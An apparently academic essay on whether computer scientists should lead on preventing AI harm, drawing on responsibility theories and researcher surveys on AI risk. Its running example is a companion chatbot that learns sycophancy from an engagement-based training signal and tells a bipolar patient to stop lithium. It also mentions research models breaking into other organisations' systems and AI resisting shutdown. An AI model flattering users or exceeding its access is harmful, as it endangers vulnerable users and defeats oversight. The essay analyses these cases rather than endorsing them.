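Wiener, Weizenbaum and Parnas all assumed that scientists must answer for what their work makes possible. Dietterich and Horvitz seem to have assumed something similar when they wrote that computer scientists must lead. This assumption needs its own argument, because the fact that AI may do serious harm shows only that somebody should prevent it, not that computer scientists should.

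In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, a lecture on who should pay to limit global warming, the Oxford political philosopher David Miller (2008) warned that when a duty falls on human beings in general, each of them can pass it to someone else. He calls the duty to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility". This responsibility is forward-looking, so it can fall on people who did nothing wrong.

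Miller (2001) proposed a way to decide who has a duty like this in *Distributing responsibilities*. Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that the method is to look for connections between the people who need help and those who might give it. Someone may have caused the harm, deserve blame for it, have benefited from it or simply be able to help. None of these connections always outweighs the others, and Miller admits that people have to rely on their intuitions when the connections point to different parties.

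People give four main reasons why the duty should fall on computer scientists. The first is that those who make a hazard must deal with it (the contribution argument). The second is that those best placed to prevent harm should do so (the capacity argument). The third is that a profession that enjoys the public's trust and a good deal of freedom owes the public protection in return (the social contract argument). The fourth is that nobody else will act in time (the vacancy argument).

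Suppose a university researcher publishes a method that trains a chatbot to give more of the replies its users respond well to, and the method improves tutoring programs. Three years later, a company uses it in a companionship app. One of the company's engineers sets the software to count a long conversation as a good response, and the app learns to agree with people. When a man with bipolar disorder says he no longer needs his lithium, the app agrees, and he ends up in hospital. What do the researcher, the engineer and the company each owe?

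### The people who made the hazard

The contribution argument is short:

1. Anyone who helps to create a hazard has a duty to help deal with it.
2. Computer scientists helped to create the hazards of AI.
3. Therefore, computer scientists have a duty to help deal with those hazards.

The first premise resembles the "polluter pays" principle, under which a factory that poisons a river must clean it up. Miller thinks the principle itself is sound, because people should answer for their effects on the world. But he objects to using it to divide the costs of climate change, partly because most of the people who caused the older emissions are dead and their descendants would have to pay. This is much less of a problem for AI, which has a shorter history, and Bengio and many others who made it work are still alive and in the field.

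The second premise is harder to defend, because many people contribute to any AI system, most of them only a little. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in a 1980 article on government officials. So many officials influence a policy that each can plausibly say the result was not his doing. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* credits Thompson with naming this "the problem of many hands".

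Engineers have the same problem. TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* describes a case in which a promising new material causes cancer when it touches washing powder, and a cleaner dies. The actions of four people together led to the death, but none of them alone seems to be responsible for it. Responsibility can be even harder to assign in research. 4TU.Ethics' *Moral responsibility in R&D networks* points out that research networks often lack a strict hierarchy or a clear division of tasks, so it may be impossible even in principle to say whose fault an outcome was. In the chatbot case, the contributors would also include the firm that trained the underlying language model, the contractors who rated its answers, and the manager who set a target for time spent in the app.

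Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, argued in 1996 that several features of computing weaken accountability. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer that gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. The causes included faulty software and the manufacturer's decision to rely on software for safety checks that earlier models had made with hardware. Hospital staff had also grown used to obscure error messages that usually meant nothing serious. A physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, eventually found out how to reproduce the fault.

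Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, which she and her co-authors have since applied to machine learning. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) list them as follows:

- Many hands, so that no one person seems to be responsible.
- Bugs, which developers can shrug off as unavoidable.
- The computer as scapegoat, when people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- Ownership without liability, when a company owns the software but does not have to answer for what it does.

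Machine learning allows new versions of the old excuses. A developer who once said that all software has bugs can now say, correctly, that all statistical models are sometimes wrong. And the company in the example might announce that "the AI made a mistake", even though people had told the app to prolong conversations.

AI developers also build on one another's work far more than programmers did in 1996. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a chain of suppliers and customers beyond which a company can no longer see what others are doing. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023). They often thought the questions in ethics guidelines were not theirs to answer, because they worked on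 one component and someone else would decide how to use it. Whoever made that decision might well have thought the questions were for the engineers to answer.

Thompson argued that officials are personally responsible for their own contributions if they knew, or ought to have known, what they were doing, however many others took part. On this view the engineer is responsible for her part, because she chose the length of the conversation as the signal and could have checked what the app would tell someone who was ill. The company set her target and took the profits, so it should compensate the man. It is less clear that the researcher did anything wrong.

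Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, offered a more ambitious reply in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005; full version 2006), which asks who is responsible for sweatshops. The usual approach, which she called the liability model, is to find the people who knowingly and voluntarily caused a harm and blame them. This works for a factory manager who has workers beaten, but not for a shopper who buys the shirt or even the store that sells it. Young cites the American department store J.C. Penney, which bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

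Iris Marion Young proposed an additional model of responsibility, the "social connection model". Under this model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a duty to help change it, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular person. The duty mostly concerns the future, and people can fulfil it only by acting together, because one shopper's boycott will not improve conditions in any factory. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* considers the model well suited to outsourcing and app-based platforms, where firms depend on one another but are separately owned. AI supply chains seem similar.

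Young's model sensibly implies that the researcher owes the man in hospital no compensation. But she should find out why her method leads to apps that flatter users, tell the people who use the method, and join others in changing how companies test such apps. Young was writing about processes that go on producing injustice while most people follow the accepted rules, so her model fits better if the whole market rewards apps for holding people's attention than if this app was a single badly made product.

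The drawback is that the model includes nearly everyone. Investors, customers and the people who label training data all contribute to the spread of AI, and Young thought that even the victims of an injustice could share the duty to end it. She accepted that some people have more of this duty than others, and in the full article she suggested four things to consider: a person's power over the process, the privilege they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. Most computer scientists have more power and privilege here than people who only use a chatbot, but less power than the executives of AI companies. So the contribution argument gives computer scientists a duty they share with many others, but it doesn't show that they should lead.

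### The people who can prevent it

According to the capacity argument, if one group can prevent a serious harm much more effectively than others, and without unreasonable sacrifice, then that group should do it. When someone gets into trouble off a crowded beach, for example, the strongest swimmer should go in, even if they did nothing to cause the danger. Computer scientists can prevent harm from AI more effectively than others because they understand how the systems work, or at least understand them better than anyone else does. People disagree about how far this expertise extends, but the argument has some problems even if it extends a long way.

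But managers and owners decide what to build. The engineer in the example may know what is wrong with the app and still be unable to delay its launch. In *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, Connolly (2024) argues that the problems with AI are social and political, so ethics teaching and codes of conduct cannot simply fix them. He wants his colleagues in computing to study power, and quotes Cory Doctorow's advice to ask "who technology does it to and who it does it for". On this view, urging computer scientists to lead directs attention to the wrong people.

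Connolly is right about the decision to launch, but a manager can act only on dangers that somebody has noticed and explained. The company could switch the app off in an afternoon, but to repair it, someone has to work out that the training signal, rather than a few bad sentences in the data, taught it to agree with patients. The researcher's duty is to design a test for flattery, because she can probably do that faster than anyone else. The engineer can propose a different signal and report the fault to whoever can change it. The company has the greatest duty under this argument, because it can withdraw the app, pay for the tests and hire a psychiatrist to review the results.

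Assigning the duty by ability alone would also be unfair. The strongest swimmer would have to keep rescuing people whom a lifeguard should have been watching. Likewise, a researcher whose method has many uses could spend the rest of her career fixing harm caused by companies that made money from it. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams asks when corporations should step in because a state has failed to. He finds it too simplistic to choose the responsible party by capacity alone, and wants an order in which different parties should act. In the app example, Miller's other connections suggest that the company should go first, because it caused the harm and benefited from the app. If it needs the researcher's help, it should pay her for her time.

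### A bargain with the public

Doctors have a legal monopoly on much of medicine and a large say in who may join the profession. In return, they are supposed to put patients first and keep dangerous colleagues away from them. The social contract argument applies the same reasoning to computing. The public trusts computer scientists with systems that can hurt people and leaves them fairly free to run their own affairs. In accepting that trust and freedom, they take on a duty to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

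One objection is that computer scientists never made such a bargain. In most countries, people can teach themselves to program and write software without getting a licence or promising anything in return. Computer scientists therefore have no monopoly that would oblige them to take on this duty.

Defenders can reply that the contract is implicit. Governments paid for much of the early research on neural networks, including in years when few companies were interested. Legislatures also left most software unregulated and let companies sell it under licences that disclaim nearly all liability. This freedom from liability, Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, is a privilege that the public grants and could withdraw by law. But companies, not the profession, received most of that privilege. At most, the reply shows that a researcher with a public grant owes something to the people who paid for it.

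Brooks suggests a way to ground the duty without the contract. Miller thinks the members of a nation share responsibility for what it does because they identify with it and benefit from belonging to it. Brooks argues that other communities can meet the same conditions and mentions professions as a possibility, citing Hegel's description of work as a second family. This might cover the self-taught programmer, who takes some pride in her field and earns a good living from it. But members of a family mostly have duties to each other, so someone would still have to show that computer scientists owe anything to outsiders.

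If there is a bargain, computer scientists have not kept their side of it very well. Connolly reports that the 2023 curriculum recommendations for computer science nearly doubled the hours for society, ethics and the profession from their 2013 level, but still gave them only 6.7% of the core hours. He also cites a finding that only 1% of the most highly cited machine learning papers mentioned possible social and ethical concerns. Computer scientists may have been breaking a promise, but it is at least as likely that hardly any of them believed they had made one.

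The argument therefore gives uneven results in the example. If a public grant paid for the researcher's work, she should at least describe the work's limits honestly and answer questions about it. The engineer may have no professional obligations beyond those in her employment contract. The company advertised its app as a companion, which invites lonely people to trust the app, so it has made its users a more definite promise than the profession ever made to the public.

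Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, disagreed with Oppenheimer about the guilt of physicists. In his 1947 article *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, he argued that society supports scientists because it wants knowledge, and that they meet their obligation by discovering things. He pointed out that nobody expects an iron miner to make sure that a hostile country never gets the scrap. He believed that if a society dislikes some use of a discovery, it should control that use itself. Bridgman thought that policing applications would leave scientists little time for science, and that imposing the job on them because they were clever amounted to letting the stupid exploit the bright.

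The philosopher of science Heather Douglas has answered this view, most fully in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. She begins with everyone's duty not to be reckless, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk with others, or negligent, which means overlooking a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A job does not normally cancel these duties. A courier who has to deliver parcels quickly still has to look out for pedestrians.

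Scientists could give up the duty to think about consequences only if someone else took it over. New research is hard for outsiders to follow, and the important choices come up during the work, so those people would have to be in the laboratory, understand the work and have the authority to interrupt it. Scientists would then lose the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas concludes that they cannot hand off all of the responsibility and keep their independence. They can share it, but only by giving up some control over their work.

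This duty covers only effects that a scientist could foresee. When James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, he had no good reason to expect an atomic bomb. By the spring of 1939, after the discovery of fission, any nuclear physicist had reason to expect one. If people in her field already knew when she published that chatbots trained on approval tend to flatter, the researcher in the example was negligent not to test for flattery or at least mention it. Otherwise she did nothing wrong, and her duty began when the first reports reached her.

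Douglas has the stronger argument, but her standard is hard to apply to general methods. Almost any improvement in training will foreseeably help somebody do harm, and may help many more people do something useful, so a researcher has to judge whether the risk is reasonable. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, notes that individual scientists may have no guidance on how to weigh their social responsibilities against their task of producing knowledge.

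### If nobody else acts in time

The vacancy argument starts from Miller's view, quoted in Brooks's *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (2011), that when people suffer in ways someone could relieve, we must hold somebody responsible for relieving it. A further premise is that governments and courts will not act in time to prevent serious harm from AI, but computer scientists could. If so, the duty falls to computer scientists by default, whether or not they caused the harm or promised to prevent it.

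In 2015 it was quite plausible that nobody else would act, since hardly any public body had the job of studying the risks of advanced AI. By 2026 several did. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models, some of them before release. The United States has a similar centre within its standards agency. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act, which, as Connolly notes, bans some uses of AI and sets out duties for the providers of high-risk systems. An AI Office in Brussels supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

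Defenders of the argument can answer that these bodies are slow or weak. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general models during negotiations. The British institute has no legal power to stop a release and relies on companies for access to their models. When research models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the public learned of it from the companies. The new bodies also need computer scientists to design and run their tests. The claim that nobody else will act is now false, but it is still reasonable to doubt that others can act well enough without help.

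Even where governments fail, it is not obvious that others must do their work for them. In his climate lecture, Miller asks whether countries that keep an agreement should do their own share, more, or less when others break it. Suppose two children are drowning and one of the two adults on the bank walks away. Most people would say the other adult should save both children if he safely can, and that he has a right to be angry afterwards. Computer scientists who step in for an absent regulator are in much the same position. They may have to do more than their share, but that does not excuse the legislators who left the work to them.

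Believing that nobody else will act can also lead people to excuse wrongdoing. Someone who is sure that disaster is close and that only they can prevent it may talk themselves into deceiving the public or ignoring the law. In *Taking responsibility responsibly*, Erck raises a related worry by asking whether Young's forward-looking duty requires people to do anything that might bring about a remedy. The duty should not extend that far. The vacancy argument gives computer scientists a reason to act early, but they are still bound by the ordinary rules about how to treat other people.

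In the chatbot case, suppose the medical regulator does not count the companion app as a medical device, and the consumer agency waits for complaints. The researcher notices the pattern first. She would not normally have to police other people's apps, but while no agency is acting, she should publish her test and warn users. Once an agency opens an inquiry, it may be enough for her to give evidence. The engineer should make sure someone with authority knows about the fault rather than assume an inspector will find it. The company has the same duty to the people who use its app whether or not a regulator oversees it.

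### Which kind of leading follows?

The contribution argument supports asking computer scientists to study the faults in their own methods and warn others about them honestly. It doesn't give them the right to decide what anyone may build or release, just as a factory's duty to clean up a river doesn't give it the right to decide how much pollution the town must accept.

The capacity argument is the best reason for computer scientists to lead on research, and it also supports their giving warnings when they are the first to see a danger. It implies that companies and governments should lead on decisions about release, because they control it. Only the vacancy argument could justify computer scientists in deciding something on everyone's behalf, as biologists did when they paused some of their experiments in 1974. That authority would last only until a public body could take over.

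The social contract argument would be the natural basis for professional standards, because a profession that accepted such a bargain would have to police its members. The public, as the other party, could change the terms. But even a genuine bargain would need somebody to carry it out. Miller assigns the burden of climate change to nations first, because a nation can divide it among its citizens and make them bear it. Computer scientists have no body with that power. The AAAI can publish a letter or convene a panel, but it cannot require an engineer to change her training signal.

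## Do computer scientists know enough, and agree enough, to lead?

The capacity argument works only if computer scientists understand AI better than other people do. Cherri Pancake, then president of the ACM, made a strong form of this claim in 2018 in an article in The Conversation introducing the society's new code of ethics. She called technological professionals the first and last lines of defence against the misuse of technology. She wrote that "nobody else understands the systems as well" and that nobody else is in a position to ensure that the connections between their components are safe.

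The argument from expertise is that whoever understands a dangerous technology best should lead the effort to make it safe. But someone can understand how AI systems work without knowing how they affect people or what they will be able to do in ten years. A heart surgeon knows how to replace a valve, but may not know why heart disease is more common in one town than in another, or whether hospitals will still need surgeons in 2050.

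### How the systems work

Pancake's claim is strongest here, although the experts' own knowledge has large gaps. Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives one answer rather than another. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, one of whom complained that "we still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI". But Pancake's claim is comparative, and an economist or a judge knows even less about how a model works inside. The gaps limit what computer scientists could promise if they led, but don't give anyone else a better claim to lead.

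A bigger problem is that computer scientists don't all know the same things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A third were equally unfamiliar with the "alignment problem", the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. The safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

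Whether people know a term is a crude test of whether they understand the subject. About half of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some of them evidently knew the idea but not its name. Still, Field is right that people who can build AI do not automatically know how to make it safe. An expert on image recognition who dismisses or predicts loss of control may have studied the subject no more than an educated outsider has.

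### What the systems do to people

Pancake was more modest about effects on society. She wrote that technologists' work can affect people in ways that are "unintended, even unpredictable", and that she was not an ethicist by training. Researchers who learned to build three-dimensional models from flat images, for example, never meant their work for surveillance or drones. She also described software that predicted who would default on a loan and was biased against people in particular areas. A computer scientist can measure that bias, but it takes other kinds of knowledge to say whether the lender is breaking the law or what happens to the families it turns away.

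The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts overlook this difference. "Epistemic Trespassing", his 2019 article in the journal *Mind*, describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgement on another in which they lack the evidence, the skills or both. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate who claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Most medical experts rejected the claim. Many important questions belong to more than one field, so Ballantyne did not think experts should simply stay in their own. He thought that those who venture out should be much less confident than they usually are, and should get help from people who know the other field.

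Most questions about the social effects of AI involve several fields. In the case of the companion app that agreed with a man who wanted to stop taking lithium, a computer scientist can find out why the app agrees with people, and a psychiatrist knows what that agreement may do to someone with bipolar disorder. Neither can judge alone whether the app is safe for such patients.

Those who want computer scientists to lead can reply that social scientists also make mistakes outside their field. A sociologist who doesn't know how developers train a chatbot might blame its flattery on biased data and recommend better data, when the actual cause is a training signal that rewards long conversations. Following her advice would cost money and leave the flattery unchanged. This is a good argument against social scientists taking over, but it doesn't justify computer scientists working alone, because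 it shows only that the sociologist needs help too.

The claim that AI could kill everyone with an engineered virus shows how hard these mixed questions can be. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, suggests that a superintelligent system might trick a person into making and releasing such a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, answers that the attempt would probably fail. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, since one wrong temperature or one step out of order can ruin everything. Xing has training that most people in this debate lack. But Larsen was talking about a system much more capable than any that exists, and no one can tell from microbiology whether such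 a system would solve the problems that biologists can't solve now.

Computer scientists increasingly study social questions without help from other disciplines. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 papers on AI, computer vision, computational linguistics, and computers and society, all posted to a public archive between 2014 and 2024. They assigned each author a discipline based on earlier publications, and counted authors as computer scientists if at least 90% of those publications were in computing or engineering. Two assistants marked whether each of about 1,000 sentences expressed an ethical or social concern. The team used these sentences to train a program that classified the sentences in the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

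Teams that included someone from the social sciences or humanities, but nobody from natural science or medicine, devoted 20.9% of their sentences to social concerns, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists. But the share of all sentences on social concerns that came from computer-science-only teams rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. Computer scientists working without other disciplines wrote more about society over the decade, though they did not work that way more often.

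This may be good news, since critics complained for years that computer scientists ignored the consequences of their work. But the method counts research on medical imaging as social, doesn't distinguish a careful argument from a passing remark, and leaves out what social scientists publish in their own journals. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that it may also count some people who study society with computers as computer scientists because of where they have published. Still, the drop from a quarter to under 4% is probably too large to result only from how authors were labelled, and it suggests that fewer of these papers have an author who would recognise a mistake about people.

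In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) offer some reasons for this separation. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background collaborated across disciplines less often than those who worked on governance or on how people and technology interact, and had a weaker preference for studies with human participants. Some objections to such studies were sound, since many of the studies are badly designed. Other objections had more to do with money. One interviewee had to give up a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of purely computational work at less than $1,000 a paper. A technical researcher admitted that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", a definition the researcher's own work had taken for granted. Most participants came through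 a conference meant to bring disciplines together, so researchers who never attend such conferences may collaborate even less.

### Where the technology is going

Foresight is easier to check than knowledge of social effects, because forecasts can be compared with what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares AI experts with the general public and with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting many kinds of events. In April and May 2026, the institute asked all three groups about a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete various software tasks, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability.

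When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. Experts forecast almost the same task length for the end of 2026 as the other groups did, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The groups disagreed more about when a model would manage eight-hour tasks. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

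Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which it estimated could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. That is a much easier standard than succeeding 80% of the time, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the forecasts were right. But the institute has also written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the superforecasters, who need not know any computer science, have judged the pace of AI slightly better than the experts have, and the public has judged it worst. Expertise seems to help people judge the pace of AI, but practice at forecasting may help more.

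Longer forecasts have changed so much that it's hard to put much trust in any one of them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016, and published its fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, the median answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. In 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, it was 2047, 12 years sooner than the year before, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042.

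The answers also depend on the wording. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the median answer in the latest round was 2098, 56 years later. The two questions aren't identical, but a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. It also describes wide disagreement among experts on a single question. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

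Researchers don't agree on how to recognise the event they are forecasting. In 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research surveyed 475 people. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. That judgement is hard to score because developers have since changed their methods as well as the size of their models. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 52.4% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. Even with a random sample this small, each figure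 could be off by eight or ten points, and people who answer a news site's poll are unlikely to be a random sample.

### What researchers say about the risks

Even without much foresight, computer scientists might still be able to lead if they agreed on which dangers to deal with. Surveys suggest that they have agreed for some time that safety deserves more attention. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2019 to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 68% thought that the field should give AI safety a higher priority. A smaller majority, 59%, supported reviewing research before publication if it had some chance of causing harm. The respondents also trusted scientific associations such as the AAAI more than governments or technology companies to shape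 AI in the public interest. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it was done three years before ChatGPT was released.

Field's respondents agreed on less. He emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Their other answers tended to fall into two groups. Some regarded AI as a tool that people can always switch off if it behaves badly, while others expected advanced AI to act on its own and resist control.

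The respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some sceptics may not have read the arguments. This is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. Most of the safety researchers in his small sample also came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. And respondents' opinions hardly changed after Field gave them a short text about AI to read, though we would expect a larger change if ignorance were the main reason for their scepticism.

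The two largest recent surveys seem to contradict each other about extinction. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that AI might cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

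AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses that December and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked respondents how likely it was that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio gives the median answer as 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean as 18.3%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. When AI Impacts combined this question with two variants, 51% of respondents gave the outcome at least a 10% chance, and 26% at least a 25% chance.

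In one survey, about 3% of researchers mentioned existential risk. In another, about five months later, half thought that something of the kind had at least a 10% chance of happening. The most likely explanation is that the researchers were answering different questions. Homeowners asked to name one worry about their house may well say damp, and can still honestly give a figure above zero when asked how likely the house is to burn down.

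The open question allows only one worry, so a researcher who thinks that misinformation is certain and extinction merely possible will probably write about misinformation. The direct question requires everyone to put a number on extinction, including people who had never considered it. People naturally use round figures like 5% and 10% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The medians in the last two rounds were exactly those figures, which may be a coincidence. The direct question also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

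O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers in a way that makes the contrast look sharper. They separated existential risk (3%) from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together the five categories make 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. She still thinks most researchers are chiefly concerned with how people use AI today, and even the combined figure supports her.

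O'Donovan and colleagues object that the direct question treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They have a point, since many of the numbers are probably not firm beliefs. If researchers really believed that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, we would expect more of them to name that as their greatest worry. But an open question can't show that the other 96.6% of respondents think extinction impossible, or even very unlikely. It would be wrong to claim either that AI researchers as a whole consider extinction their main concern or that they dismiss it.

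Nine in ten of the people whom AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and O'Donovan and colleagues had an even lower response rate of 7.6%. Those who replied may care more about the subject than those who didn't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows an extreme case of this problem, because it surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event on existential risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023. The surveys of researchers are much less skewed, but according to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes that people at frontier AI companies, who work on the newest models, are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

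### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

The disagreement is just as wide among the most distinguished researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects their published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Hinton's was 10–20%, Bengio's 20% and LeCun's less than 0.01%. These figures come from different interviews and may not refer to the same outcome or period, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

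Hinton argues that people have never before created anything that might soon be more intelligent than they are, so they have no experience of controlling it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying on the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Bengio is most concerned about systems that act instead of only answering questions. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to escape human control were on the horizon.

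LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, rejects several steps in this argument. He doesn't think large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will reach human-level intelligence, and the magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still held this view. He has also argued in debates and interviews that a wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not have one. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by building it, finding the faults and correcting them.

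Hinton and Bengio's answer to the second point is that, if instrumental convergence is right, a machine with no wish to dominate might still resist being switched off so that it can finish its task. The research models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 give this view some support. But the break-ins don't show that a more capable system would resist being switched off, and LeCun could say that engineers find and fix faults of this kind. His comparison with jet engines is weakest for a failure that nobody survives, because no one would be left to fix the fault.

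Comparing their records doesn't help much. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could, but hospitals still employ them. In 2022 LeCun said that no language model trained only on text would learn that an object resting on a table moves when the table does, but models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. All three men understand neural networks about as well as anyone alive and still disagree, so that kind of knowledge presumably can't settle the question.

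### Can a divided community lead?

Computer scientists disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe from AI is one in ten or less than one in ten thousand, but that doesn't necessarily make them unfit to lead. People often agree on what to do while disagreeing about the odds, just as two sailors who expect different weather can both want a lifeboat on board.

Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and would reduce the chance of a disaster by a fraction *r*. If the disaster would do damage worth *L*, and its chance without the precaution is *p*, the precaution is worth taking when

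*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the damage would be $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, and a precaution reduces the risk by a tenth. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of 10% should be willing to pay up to $1 trillion for the precaution. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01%, the top of LeCun's range, should pay up to $1 billion. Both should support a testing programme that costs $500 million, but only the first should support a pause that costs the industry $200 billion. Extinction would do far more than $100 trillion of damage, if it can be priced at all, which would raise both limits. LeCun would also count some drawbacks that Hinton might not, such as the danger that strict rules would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies.

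The surveys offer some evidence that researchers think this way. In Field's survey, 43% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% thought that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Dietterich and Horvitz held much the same position on loss of control in 2015. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, a view one can accept without settling the probability of extinction.

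Some of this agreement, however, is on statements that require no sacrifice from researchers, such as that other people should be concerned or that safety deserves a higher priority. Fewer of the researchers in 2019 supported a review that might have delayed their own papers. People who see AI as a tool may take safety research to mean better testing of products already on sale, while people who see it as a potential opponent may take it to mean finding out whether anyone can control a system that does not yet exist. Both kinds of work need money and good students, so even a community that agrees on safety research in general has to argue about how to divide them.

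This agreement does not extend to measures that would burden everyone. In the Cybernews poll, according to Playtech, 39.2% of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. The sample is too small and too doubtful to show which option most AI researchers prefer. But the calculation predicts this kind of disagreement, because whether to support a slowdown or a pause depends on how likely one thinks the disaster is. Computer scientists could therefore lead on testing and research without settling their dispute. If a government asked them whether to halt the training of the largest models, it would get several answers, and it could not choose between them by learning more computer science.

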